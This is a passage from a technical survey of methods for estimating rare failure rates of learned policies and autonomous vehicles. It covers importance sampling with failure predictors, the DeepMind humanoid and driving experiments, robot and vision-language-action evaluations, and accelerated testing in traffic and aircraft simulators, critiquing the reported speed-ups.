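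The team trained five humanoid policies, each for fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing that policy with 300,000 plain rollouts, more episodes than it was trained on, would still have a 7% chance of recording no falls.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

The failure predictor f(x, θ) is a network that estimates the probability of failure from start state x. The input θ records how far training had progressed and how much random noise the policy was adding to its actions to explore. Every logged episode supplies a start state, a value of θ and an outcome. Uesato and his co-authors discarded episodes from the beginning of training, when the policy failed constantly, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car.

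They call this a continuation approach and explain it with an idealised case in which f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g describes how difficult each start state is and h describes how error-prone the policy is at that stage of training. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes gives 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final value of h is still hard to learn, but sampling does not require it.

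The sampler described earlier keeps each start state with probability f(x)^α, and α = ½ gives the square-root rule. The estimate from N episodes is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{Z}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{episode } i \text{ fails}\}}{f(x_i)^{\alpha}},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[f(x)^{\alpha}\big]$$

Z is the average acceptance probability. The tester estimates it by applying the predictor to many extra start states, which takes no rollouts. With α = ½, the sampler keeps a pose whose predicted risk is 0.04 with probability 0.2, and one whose predicted risk is 0.0004 with probability 0.02. It therefore tests the first pose ten times as often and gives each fall from it a tenth of the weight. If every prediction were four times too high, the acceptance probabilities and Z would double, and the weights would stay the same.

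The exponent α corrects errors in how the predictions vary with the true risk. If the predictor outputs the square root of the true risk, giving 0.1 where the risk is 0.01 and 0.01 where it is 0.0001, then α = 1 restores the square-root rule. If it outputs the square of the true risk, α = ¼ does. This is why the earlier advice was to raise the exponent when predictions are too high, even though an error by the same factor everywhere cancels out.

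Uesato and his co-authors did not run the cross-entropy method or subset simulation, because both need a severity score and their only signal was whether the policy had failed. But the simulator also supplies the humanoid's head height, and the lowest height in each episode could have served as a score. This score would help if near-falls are common and resemble falls, but not if the humanoid usually stays steady until it suddenly falls. The savings below are therefore relative to plain Monte Carlo only.

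### Why finding a failure is so much easier than estimating the rate

To search for a fall, the tester draws 10,000 poses, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the humanoid falls. For the car, the tester draws 1,000 tracks at a time. The search figures below are medians over five policies. The estimation figures give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate.

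| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 | 3,100 |
| Estimating the rate, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 | 34 |

In computing time, finding a humanoid fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, or 76 minutes including the training of the predictor.

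A search for failures can use only the worst start states, but an estimate of the failure rate has to account for failures from all of them. Suppose one pose in 10,000 makes the humanoid fall 3% of the time, another 2% of poses make it fall 0.03% of the time, and the rest are safe. The overall rate is 9 × 10⁻⁶, or one fall in about 111,000 episodes. A search that always uses the worst poses needs 33 episodes on average to find a fall, a speed-up of about 3,300. But those poses account for only a third of all falls, so an estimator also has to sample the poses that cause falls less often. Even with a perfect predictor and the square-root rule, the speed-up for estimation is only 68.

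A factor of three is also a loose standard. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, 510,000 plain rollouts contain fewer than five falls on average. Uesato and colleagues argue that their results demonstrate good coverage of the possible failures, because badly undersampling any of them would greatly increase the variance. That variance might not appear in the test, though, because an estimator that entirely missed a failure mode responsible for half of all falls would usually return about half the true rate, which is within the factor of three. The team repeated the comparison with stricter and looser factors, and the predictor remained clearly better than plain Monte Carlo.

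The reference rates came from 20 million plain rollouts for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. Two standard errors are at most 20% of the humanoid's rate and 5% of the car's.

### Choosing among fifty versions of a policy

Training produces many versions of a policy, and the last is not necessarily the safest. Uesato and his co-authors took 50 versions of the humanoid policy, evenly spaced over training after the early stage, and tried to pick the one with the lowest failure rate. By the end of the evaluation, plain Monte Carlo had recorded no falls for 36 of them, so the choice among those 36 was random. If 500,000 episodes were split equally among the 50 versions, a version that falls once in 110,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of completing its 10,000 without a fall.

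The predictor-guided estimator quickly produced falls from the weak versions and selected a version that failed less than a third as often as the one plain Monte Carlo selected. To judge these choices, the team ran another 160,000 plain episodes for each version, which took a total of 231 days of processor time. Two versions still never fell, and the team assigned each a rate of one in 160,000. The failure rate went up and down during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

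A tester who selects the policy with the lowest of fifty estimated violation rates should estimate its rate again with fresh rollouts. The original estimate is likely to be too low, partly because choosing the lowest estimate favors policies whose rates were underestimated by chance.

### When strong and weak versions fail differently

The continuation approach assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. An invented example shows how this assumption can be wrong. Early versions of a humanoid policy often fall from leaning poses, which make up 0.1% of starts. The final version has learned a quick recovery step, so it falls from only 0.1% of leaning poses. But the step trips it in 0.8% of starts with crossed legs, which early versions handled by standing still. Crossed-leg poses also make up 0.1% of starts, so the final version's true failure rate is 10⁻⁶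 from leaning poses plus 8 × 10⁻⁶ from crossed-leg poses, or 9 × 10⁻⁶.

Suppose the predictor, trained mostly on early versions, gives leaning poses a risk of 0.25 and every other pose 10⁻⁶. With α = ½, a third of 15,000 test episodes start from leaning poses and produce about five falls. Only about ten episodes start from crossed-leg poses, and the chance that none of them ends in a fall is 92%. When none does, the tester typically reports a rate of about 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 45%, although the true rate is nine times as high. In the other 8% of experiments, a crossed-leg fall usually makes the estimate about eleven times too high.

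Uesato and his co-authors acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the failure modes look nothing alike, and they offer three safeguards:

- A predictor trained on weaker versions usually overestimates the risk. A uniform overestimate cancels, however, so this helps only where it raises the predictions for neglected poses relative to the rest.
- The humanoid's predictor compares each pose with the 32 most similar poses in the log and moves towards a risk of one half if none is close. This protects against unfamiliar poses. In the invented case the crossed-leg poses are familiar, and the log records that the policy stood.
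- The tester can run plain Monte Carlo alongside and prefer its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This limits the cost to twice that of plain Monte Carlo. In the invented case, though, 15,000 plain rollouts have an 87% chance of containing no falls, so the tester would keep the estimate that is too low.

The DeepMind team also reran the start states from which earlier versions had failed, which partly tests the assumption. For the median humanoid policy, finding a fall this way took about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000, so the old failures were informative. But for one of the five policies, none of the old start states produced a fall. For the car, fewer than 20 of the logged failures had happened on tracks that the test distribution could produce, and the final policy drove those tracks safely.

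Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, tested the assumption more directly. They took training logs for a parking car, a humanoid and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that drives from camera images, and reran the logged start configurations with the final policy. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
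| Logged failures that passed when rerun | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Logged passes that failed when rerun | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Final failure rate after a logged failure | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Final failure rate after a logged pass | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of final failures with a logged pass | 30% | 57% | 44% |

The final policy was at least ten times as likely to fail on a configuration with a logged failure, which supports using the log. Yet more than half of the humanoid's final failures came from configurations that an earlier version had passed. Chance could explain this. If a configuration causes a fall 30% of the time, two runs of the same policy will often differ, and over many configurations the changes in each direction will roughly balance. The humanoid had 439 changes in one direction and 406 in the other, which is close enough to fit a policy that had not changed. Rerunning each configuration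 many times would distinguish chance from a real change in the policy. These policies fail in 1% to 13% of episodes, so the results provide little evidence about whether the last rare failures of a strong policy resemble earlier ones.

Several testing tools use the log to search for failures without estimating the failure rate. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) train a classifier on logged start configurations, then mutate configurations to raise the risk it predicts. Their tool, Indago, found 50% more failures than DeepMind's sampling search. *DreamTest* replaces the classifier with a world model, a network that predicts an episode step by step. On the parking task, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 simulator runs, compared with 0.5 for random testing.

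A search guided by an accurate predictor can also keep returning to known failures. In one DonkeyCar test, 33 of the 37 failures that *DreamTest* found were exact repeats from the log. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore adds a reward for configurations unlike those already found. These tools use the predicted risk only to rank configurations, and Xu and colleagues warn that their predicted risk may not be a calibrated probability. Importance sampling can still use such a score, because the weights depend on the probabilities with which the tester sampled the configurations.

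### A walking robot on uneven ground

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Dense-AI (He et al.) trained an uncalibrated score of this kind, a criticality model, on the outcomes of rollouts. They used it to improve policies and to estimate a failure rate for a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. At each step, the tester places a bump or hollow near the robot, choosing its position, radius and height from a grid of 10,000 combinations. The robot fails if it falls, hits its body or thighs too hard, gets stuck, or does not reach the end of the terrain within the time limit.

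The model reads the robot's state and scores all 10,000 combinations. If the highest score exceeds 0.3, the tester samples from

$$q(u\mid s)=0.99\,\frac{C(s,u)}{\sum_{u'}C(s,u')}+\frac{0.01}{10{,}000}$$

where C(s, u) is the score of combination u in state s. Otherwise every combination is equally likely, as in the nominal distribution. The second term gives every combination a positive probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. A further rule returns to uniform sampling once the rollout's weight has become very small, which stops the proposal from making an already improbable rollout even less probable. In the team's robot-arm simulations, that rule applies below 0.01.

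This mixture limits the weight less than the defensive mixtures described earlier. Drawing 1% of whole rollouts from the nominal distribution would cap each rollout's weight at 100. This mixture instead mixes in 1% at every step, which caps only each step's ratio at 100. Two steps could therefore multiply the weight by as much as 10,000, and an evaluation can last 30 steps.

From 119,990 weighted rollouts, He et al. estimated a failure rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ for the original policy. Their improved system switches to a specialist policy when the risk score exceeds a threshold. After six rounds of training, its estimated failure rate was 2.43 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering the threshold reduced this to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ without further training, 59% below the original policy's rate. They chose the new threshold using separate rollouts.

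Plain counting with the same budget would have produced about 43 failures from the original policy, for a relative error of 15%. When the team matched the two systems' rollouts from the weighted evaluation by random seed, 681 that had failed with the original policy succeeded with the improved one, and 335 changed the other way. The original policy therefore failed at least 681 times, which would give a relative error of about 4% if the weights were equal. Unequal weights reduce this advantage, but the failure count alone isn't enough to calculate by how much. The paper reports an effective sample size only for its physical trials, where it was 12.4 for 50 trials.

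The appendix on evaluation recommends calculating uncertainty from each rollout's weighted outcome and judging precision from the realised weights, because the form of the proposal distribution does not guarantee lower variance. For the Go2, the team computed bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the recorded rollouts and recalculating the estimate. A bootstrap only reuses recorded rollouts, so it cannot reveal a rare failure with a large weight that the sample missed.

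The same criticality model selects the training data, decides when the specialist acts and guides the evaluation. If it fails to recognise one kind of dangerous bump, the specialist gets little practice on it, the switch may not respond to it, and the test rarely includes it. Suppose such bumps cause failures at a nominal rate of 10⁻⁴, and the model scores them near zero at a step where it scores others highly. Plain Monte Carlo would record about 12 of these failures in 120,000 rollouts. The proposal would make them 100 times rarer, so there is an 89% chance that the test would record none. If one did occur, it would add 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, more than twice the original policy's entire failure rate.

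At these rates a direct check is practical. According to the appendix, about 280,000 plain rollouts would contain 100 failures of the original policy, and that is little more than twice the number of rollouts in the weighted evaluation. The paper does not report such a check, so the Go2 figures, unlike the DeepMind experiments, do not test the estimator against a known rate.

### Policies that follow written instructions

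Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In simulation, they fail often enough that He and his co-authors could estimate the failure rates of two such policies by plain counting. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, their method reduced the failure rate from 1.87% to 1.40%. They ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 start states and calculated the uncertainty by resampling start states, because runs from the same state are not independent. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.12 to 0.82 percentage points. On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, the failure rate in 1,000 episodes fell from 14.4% to 13.3%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

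Tests designed to provoke failures produce far higher figures. *RedVLA* (2026) places OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, in risky scenes. Averaged over ten runs, 91.5% of attempts in one category led to misuse of a dangerous item, and 96.7% in another damaged the robot. These are failure probabilities given a risky scene, so calculating a violation probability from them also requires knowing how often such scenes arise. If the scenes behind the 96.7% figure occurred once in 100,000 rollouts, they would contribute about 10⁻⁵ to μ. *FATE-VLA* (2026) uses a classifier to steer test generation towards failures and finds substantially more of them than random testing does for three of the four models it examines. The share of its tests that fail likewise depends on how it chose them.

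Other recent methods also reduce the number of trials needed, but they measure different quantities. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare policies using measures richer than pass or fail, and need up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods that fix the number in advance. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, fit a statistical model of performance across conditions such as object position and camera angle, then choose the most informative next trial. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to bound a policy's average performance. A narrow interval around an average success rate of 90% is almost no help in estimating the rate of an accident that happens once in a million runs.

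### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling works by causing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, object that this can be dangerous in itself when the failures are severe, even during testing. The objection has little force for a simulated humanoid but more for a system that acts on the real world. They instead extrapolate from ordinary test runs, using an earlier method by Jones and colleagues. The method gives each task a continuous risk score and assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of tasks scoring above τ is a straight line:

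$$\log P(\text{score}>\tau)\approx a\tau+b$$

The tester fits a and b to the highest scores and extends the line. Suppose one task in 1,000 scores above 10, and each further 2 points make a score ten times rarer. The line then predicts that one task in a million scores above 16.

The prediction can fail because the true tail curves, or because the test tasks do not include a rare and dangerous kind. If one task in 100,000 contains a trap, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of including none, while a million tasks in operation would include about ten. The line then fits only the ordinary tasks and usually underestimates the worst score. A proposal that misses a failure mode causes a similar problem, but here no choice of weights can correct it.

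Schwarzer and Niekum train the policy so that its risk is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training tasks into a small set that represents testing and a large set that represents operation. They then train the policy to reduce the error of the forecast from the small set, and block any update that would do so by making a task riskier. They tested this in a grid world with rare traps, where the risk score is the expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and training the policy only to earn more reward did about as well. Also correcting the forecasts after training raised the factors to 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary reward training.

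## Case studies in driving and aircraft simulators

Most of the systems tested so far were fast to simulate, so plain Monte Carlo could supply a reference rate. Realistic traffic is slower to simulate, and the nominal distribution has to describe how other people drive, which researchers estimate from recordings. Where crashes are common enough, they can still compare an importance sampling estimate with a plain Monte Carlo one. Agreement supports the estimator but doesn't test the traffic model, because both estimates use it.

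Most of these studies report an acceleration factor, the amount of ordinary testing divided by the amount of accelerated testing needed for the same precision. The amounts can be measured in rollouts, miles or hours, and the choice of unit can change the factor a hundredfold.

### Unsafe lane changes

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) simulated other cars cutting in front of an automated car. The simulation drew on recordings from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 98 instrumented cars had logged 403,581 lane changes. In about 174,000 of these, the following car was closing in on the car that had changed lanes. The researchers fitted distributions to three quantities at the moment of the lane change: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The tested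 policy was hand-written and combined cruise control with an emergency brake modelled on a 2011 Volvo.

The proposal distribution uses exponential tilting to favour smaller gaps and shorter times to collision, and the cross-entropy method chooses how far to tilt each distribution. For conflicts, in which the automated car enters a zone around the other car that extends 30 feet behind it, the method shortened the gaps and hardly changed the times to collision. For crashes it did the reverse, because the emergency brake responds to the time to collision.

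The abstract gives an acceleration factor of 2,000 to 20,000, which comes from these figures:

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles simulated | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The ordinary miles include all the driving between lane changes. The instrumented cars met one closing lane change every 7.64 miles, whereas a simulated run covers only the few seconds after the other car crosses the line. For conflicts, plain Monte Carlo needed 5,900 runs in the same lane-change simulator and importance sampling needed 364, or 16 times fewer. Each accelerated run covered an average of 0.045 miles, which is 170 times shorter than 7.64 miles. Multiplying the two reductions gives the published factor, to within rounding.

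Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the factor combines the savings from importance sampling and from leaving out the driving between lane changes. For crashes, the published mileage corresponds to about 6.2 million ordinary lane changes. If an accelerated run covered between 0.045 and 0.1 miles, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes by a factor of roughly 70 to 150. The rest of the saving came from leaving out the driving in between, which plain Monte Carlo can do too.

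The precision standard was an 80% confidence interval of ±20%, or a relative error of 16%, which plain Monte Carlo reaches after about 41 crashes. In 47.1 million miles, 41 crashes is one every 1.15 million miles. This rate covers only crashes into a car that has just cut in. The simulation leaves out other kinds of crash that could happen in the miles between lane changes.

### A complete driving system in learned traffic

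In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested driving systems that had to work from simulated sensor data rather than the exact distances and speeds given to the car in the lane-change study. One policy steered mainly by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other was a neural network that also took rendered camera images as input. Each drove about 2 kilometres of a simulated Californian motorway among five other vehicles.

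To model those vehicles, the team trained several neural networks to imitate drivers filmed on the same road, then fitted a normal distribution to the networks' weights. For each rollout, they drew the 404 weights of the last layer from this distribution, which set the surrounding traffic's driving style for the whole rollout. They also drew the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds.

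This design avoids multiplying ratios over time, because the importance weight depends only on the initial draw. However, the tester cannot control what the drivers do moment by moment, and the remaining randomness adds variance. The team used the cross-entropy method to choose the proposal, but limited the shift in each network weight to 0.01 to keep the importance weights stable and the driving reasonably human. Under the fitted proposal, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

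The experiments measured how often the time to collision fell below a limit, although the abstract refers to the probability of an accident. With small limits, many of these events are sideswipes, because the team measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car. For the lidar policy, the team was able to run 1.3 million plain rollouts as a reference. The table gives events per million rollouts with standard errors. The last column is the variance of 100,000 plain rollouts divided by that of 100,000 weighted ones, calculated from these figures.

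| Time-to-collision limit | Plain, 1.3 million rollouts | Weighted, 100,000 rollouts | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 1.6 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 3.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 0.95 |

Importance sampling helped with the rarer events but gave no advantage at 0.20 seconds. The ratio at 0.14 seconds is uncertain because the reference contains only about 16 events. O'Kelly and colleagues report variance reductions of 2 to 16 times across their settings. At 0.19 seconds, the weighted estimate is about 2.5 standard errors too low, which may be due to chance or to the proposal covering some events poorly.

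These comparisons leave out the rollouts used for training. The team fitted the lidar proposal in 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts each, which brought the total for the weighted estimates to 600,000. Plain Monte Carlo with 600,000 rollouts would have had a smaller standard error at every limit in the table.

Camera simulations run about 15 times slower, so the team used fewer rollouts for the camera policy, with 20,000 for training and 50,000 for the estimate. At a limit of 0.22 seconds, the weighted method gave 59 ± 18 events per million, while 50,000 plain rollouts gave 113 ± 46. The weighted estimates were also lower at the other three limits. The limits are nested, so the four comparisons are not independent, but the pattern fits importance sampling's tendency to underestimate. The team did not have a longer run that could settle the difference.

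The abstract reports a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo and one of 10 to 300P times over real-world testing, where P is the number of processors. The first is the ratio of dangerous events per rollout, but more violations do not guarantee a lower variance, as the theory showed. The second multiplies that ratio by how much faster than real time the simulator runs on P processors. Using ten times as many processors would therefore multiply the second figure by ten without improving the method's statistical efficiency.

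### Changing traffic only at critical moments

A drive of several kilometres involves hundreds of decisions by nearby drivers. If the proposal changes all of them, the weight is a product of hundreds of ratios. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) leave nearly all of the decisions unchanged in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*.

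The University of Michigan team first built a nominal distribution from recordings of daytime motorway driving on dry roads. Once a second, each simulated driver picks one of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each manoeuvre is the frequency with which recorded drivers chose it in similar situations.

For every nearby vehicle, the program then multiplies the nominal probability of each manoeuvre u by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash. The team calls the product criticality. At each moment, the program changes the behaviour of at most one vehicle, the one with the highest total criticality, and only if that total exceeds a threshold. The vehicle's manoeuvre comes from

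$$q(u\mid s)=\varepsilon\,\pi(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\pi(u\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,u)}{\sum_{u'}\pi(u'\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,u')}$$

where π is the nominal distribution and Q̂ is the estimated crash probability. The fraction is the ideal step-by-step proposal from the theory, with an estimate in place of the true Q. The team cannot look inside the tested car, so they calculate Q̂ for a stand-in built from standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. The share ε of nominal behaviour protects against errors in Q̂.

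At every other moment the proposal equals the nominal distribution, as in the Go2 robot tests by He and colleagues, and the ratio is exactly 1. The weight is therefore a product over the critical moments alone:

$$w=\prod_{t\ \text{critical}}\frac{\pi(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)}$$

In tests of the first of two simulated cars, nearby vehicles made about 381 manoeuvres per mile, and the program altered 6.5 of them, or 1.7%. A 400-metre test would therefore include about 95 manoeuvres, about 1.6 of them altered. If the program altered all 95, and their likelihood ratios were independent with a mean square of 1.1 each, the mean square of the product would be 1.1⁹⁵, or about 8,600. With two altered manoeuvres, it would be 1.21.

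Feng and colleagues prove that the variance then splits into two parts. One measures how well the proposal fits the critical manoeuvres, and the other comes from the randomness left at its nominal probabilities. The second part is small only if the altered manoeuvres largely determine whether there is a crash. Crashes that begin at moments the program does not classify as critical stay as rare as in ordinary driving.

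The first simulated car followed rules similar to the stand-in's, and the team trained the second by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of 400-metre tests needed for an interval of ±30%:

| Tested car | Miles per accident | Plain Monte Carlo | Altered traffic | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |

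The simulated runs are the same length in both sets of tests, so these factors do not include the saving from skipped driving, which accounts for most of the saving in the lane-change study.

The true rates are known here because the traffic simulator is simple and the team had 500 processor cores. Even so, plain Monte Carlo took 2.7 days for the second car. The two methods agreed on the accident rates within the stated precision, but the plain Monte Carlo runs produced only about 20 accidents per car. With so few accidents, the comparison can reveal an estimate that is several times too low, but not one that is 20% too low.

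The table understates the uncertainty in the number of accelerated tests. When the team repeated the experiment ten times for each of three values of ε, the second car needed an average of 9,400, 2,270 and 6,010 tests respectively, compared with 23,200 in the single run. These averages would put its factor between 15,000 and 62,000. For the first car, the repeats took longer than the single run and gave factors of about 240 to 390. Some of this variation may come from the stopping rule. A run ends when the interval calculated from the sample is narrow enough, which can happen early if no heavily weighted accident has occurred yet.

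### Training the traffic with dense reinforcement learning

Choosing ε by hand and combining simple driving situations into a crash estimate limit how complex the traffic can be. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to output the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that a chosen vehicle carries out a dangerous manoeuvre. A criticality measure still selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

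Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost every step it trains on is irrelevant to crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes those steps from the training data and connects each critical state directly to the next. In the motorway experiments, it discarded about 99.7% to 99.8% of steps. This provably leaves the average training gradient unchanged and does not raise its variance, provided that no action in a discarded state would have changed the expected outcome. In practice, the method identifies such states approximately.

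The training reward comes straight from the variance formula. With b as the distribution that generates the training data, and q as the proposal being trained, the reward for a trajectory τ is

$$r(\tau)=-\mathbf 1\{\text{crash}\}\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,\frac{p(\tau)}{b(\tau)}$$

When the reward is averaged over data from b, one factor of b cancels, and the average equals minus the mean square of a rollout's contribution under q. Maximising the average reward therefore minimises the variance of the estimate.

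The team generated the training data with a b that stayed fixed throughout training and had a 1% chance of the dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment. When they tried using the current proposal instead, setting b = q, crashes became more frequent during training but the estimated crash rate came out too low. A crash reduces the reward only if it appears in the data, so training can raise the measured reward by making a heavily weighted crash so rare that it no longer appears, even though the true variance increases.

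They repeated the ±30% test on several motorways. The factor compares numbers of tests of the same length:

| Length of test | Lanes | Plain Monte Carlo | Trained traffic | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 2 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 400 m | 3 | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 4 km | 2 | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| 4 km | 3 | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 3 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

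In a simulated German roundabout, the factor was 2,370. The same trained traffic also worked for a second car without retraining, with a factor of about 1,000, so a tester can spread the training effort over several cars.

In the first row, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of tests instead of 0.000016%, about 20,000 times as often. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only about 2,000 because the importance weights are uneven. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 30 crashes for a 90% interval of ±30%. The 91,000 accelerated tests contain about 290 crashes, so each crash provides about a tenth as much information as an equally weighted one.

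The lower factor for the 25-kilometre test has two likely causes. Crashes are more common on a longer trip, so plain Monte Carlo needs fewer trips. The weight is also a product of more ratios. At 30 metres per second, a 25-kilometre trip has about 8,300 steps, and if 0.24% of them are critical, about 20 ratios enter the weight, compared with three or four on a 4-kilometre trip. The number of ratios still grows with distance, but more slowly than it would if behaviour were changed at every step.

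For the two-lane, 400-metre case, Feng and colleagues checked the estimate from 3.15 million accelerated tests against 234 million plain tests. At the reported crash rate, the plain tests would contain about 37 crashes, which gives a relative error of 16%. The accelerated tests probably gave the more precise estimate. Feng and colleagues also found that the two sets of tests agreed on how often each type of crash happened, but with about 37 crashes split among the types, this comparison could miss large errors in the rarer ones.

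### The track tests and the 99.99% figure

The same team then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre motorway loop and an urban track in Michigan. All the other vehicles were virtual. A traffic simulator tracked the real car's position and moved them around it, so collisions were harmless. The estimate reached the ±30% standard after about 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 on the urban track. The team estimates that ordinary testing would need 25 million and 21 million tests, or about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many.

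These factors are much larger than the simulated ones because the team simplified the traffic. With the realistic model, they expected to need about 10,000 loops instead of 10 million, a factor of about 1,000. That was still too many for an academic group, so they replaced the recorded manoeuvre frequencies with randomised versions of two standard driver models. In 2021, Feng and colleagues had compared standard driver models with recorded motorway driving and found them too unnatural to use directly. The randomised versions may be better, but the crash rates from the track are still for a real car in simplified traffic.

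The tests included the car's planning software, steering, brakes and communication delays, but not its ability to detect other vehicles, because the simulator sent their positions to the car by radio. Nobody could check the crash rates by counting crashes, because ordinary Monte Carlo would have required 25 million loops.

The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* is the source of a widely repeated claim that this work reduces required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. No experiment in the paper produced that factor. The simulations gave factors of 940 to 2,370 (99.89% to 99.96%), and the track tests gave a reduction of more than 99.999%. A factor of 10,000 is in the middle of the paper's range of 1,000 to 100,000, while the university's headline uses a factor of 1,000.

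Whichever figure one uses, it applies only to the number of tests needed to estimate one crash rate to within ±30% under one traffic model. It does not mean that one mile on a track can replace 10,000 miles of road driving, because road driving also exposes a car to weather, unusual objects and sensor faults, and the virtual traffic included none of these.

### Aircraft encounters

Studies of aircraft collision risk usually simulate encounters, in which two aircraft are already close enough that they might collide. This gives the risk per encounter, which the tester multiplies by the frequency of encounters to get the risk per flight hour. If a collision-avoidance system fails in 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters and an aircraft has one encounter per 100 flight hours, the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. An error in the encounter frequency changes the estimated hourly risk by the same proportion, and simulating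 more encounters does not reduce that error.

The sequential proposal that Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams developed in 2010 suits this problem because an encounter unfolds over many steps. But the table of states grows quickly, as it does with the cars at a road junction. With 50 values each for the altitude difference, the two climb rates and the time left, the table has 6.25 million entries. Adding four horizontal variables with 50 values each raises this to about 4 × 10¹³.

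In 2016, Kim and Kochenderfer used the cross-entropy method to estimate aircraft collision risk, since it needs no such table. In a collision-avoidance test by Delecki and colleagues, the cross-entropy baseline had an average error of 26%, which gives some idea of the accuracy to expect. Their simulator had a single intruder whose climb rate varied. This is far simpler than an airspace with many aircraft, and the results for real collision-avoidance systems could be better or worse.

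### Selecting cases from recorded crashes and driving

The traffic models above generate new situations from fitted distributions, but a tester can also start from recorded events and choose which ones to simulate. Yang, Imberg and colleagues, based mainly at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, did this for an automatic emergency brake in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* (2025).

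The team took 44 real rear-end crashes and replaced the following driver's braking with a model of a driver who may look away from the road or brake too gently. Each crash had 67 possible glance durations and 15 braking strengths. The team ran 88,440 simulations to cover every combination with and without the emergency brake, which gave the exact answer for this model. The brake prevented 84.5% of the crashes and reduced the average impact speed from 26.3 to 3.0 km/h, counting prevented crashes as 0 km/h.

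One study compares importance sampling with active sampling, which uses a machine-learning model to predict the outcomes of simulations not yet run and takes the next samples where they should reduce the error most. Active sampling was more efficient when both methods were used in their basic form, but the two performed equally well with either of two improvements.

The first improvement uses knowledge of driving to skip simulations whose result is already clear. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds avoids a crash, one who looks away for one second and brakes equally hard should avoid it too. This reasoning is similar to the monotonicity assumption behind the deep importance-sampling bounds. Used with active sampling, the improvement reduced the root-mean-square error by up to 90%. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a 90% reduction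 would otherwise take 100 times as many simulations.

The second improvement, stratification, samples each of the 44 original crashes separately and then averages the results. The share of simulated drivers who crashed ranged from 0.04% to 100% across these cases, so a sampler that pooled them could easily draw too few samples from some.

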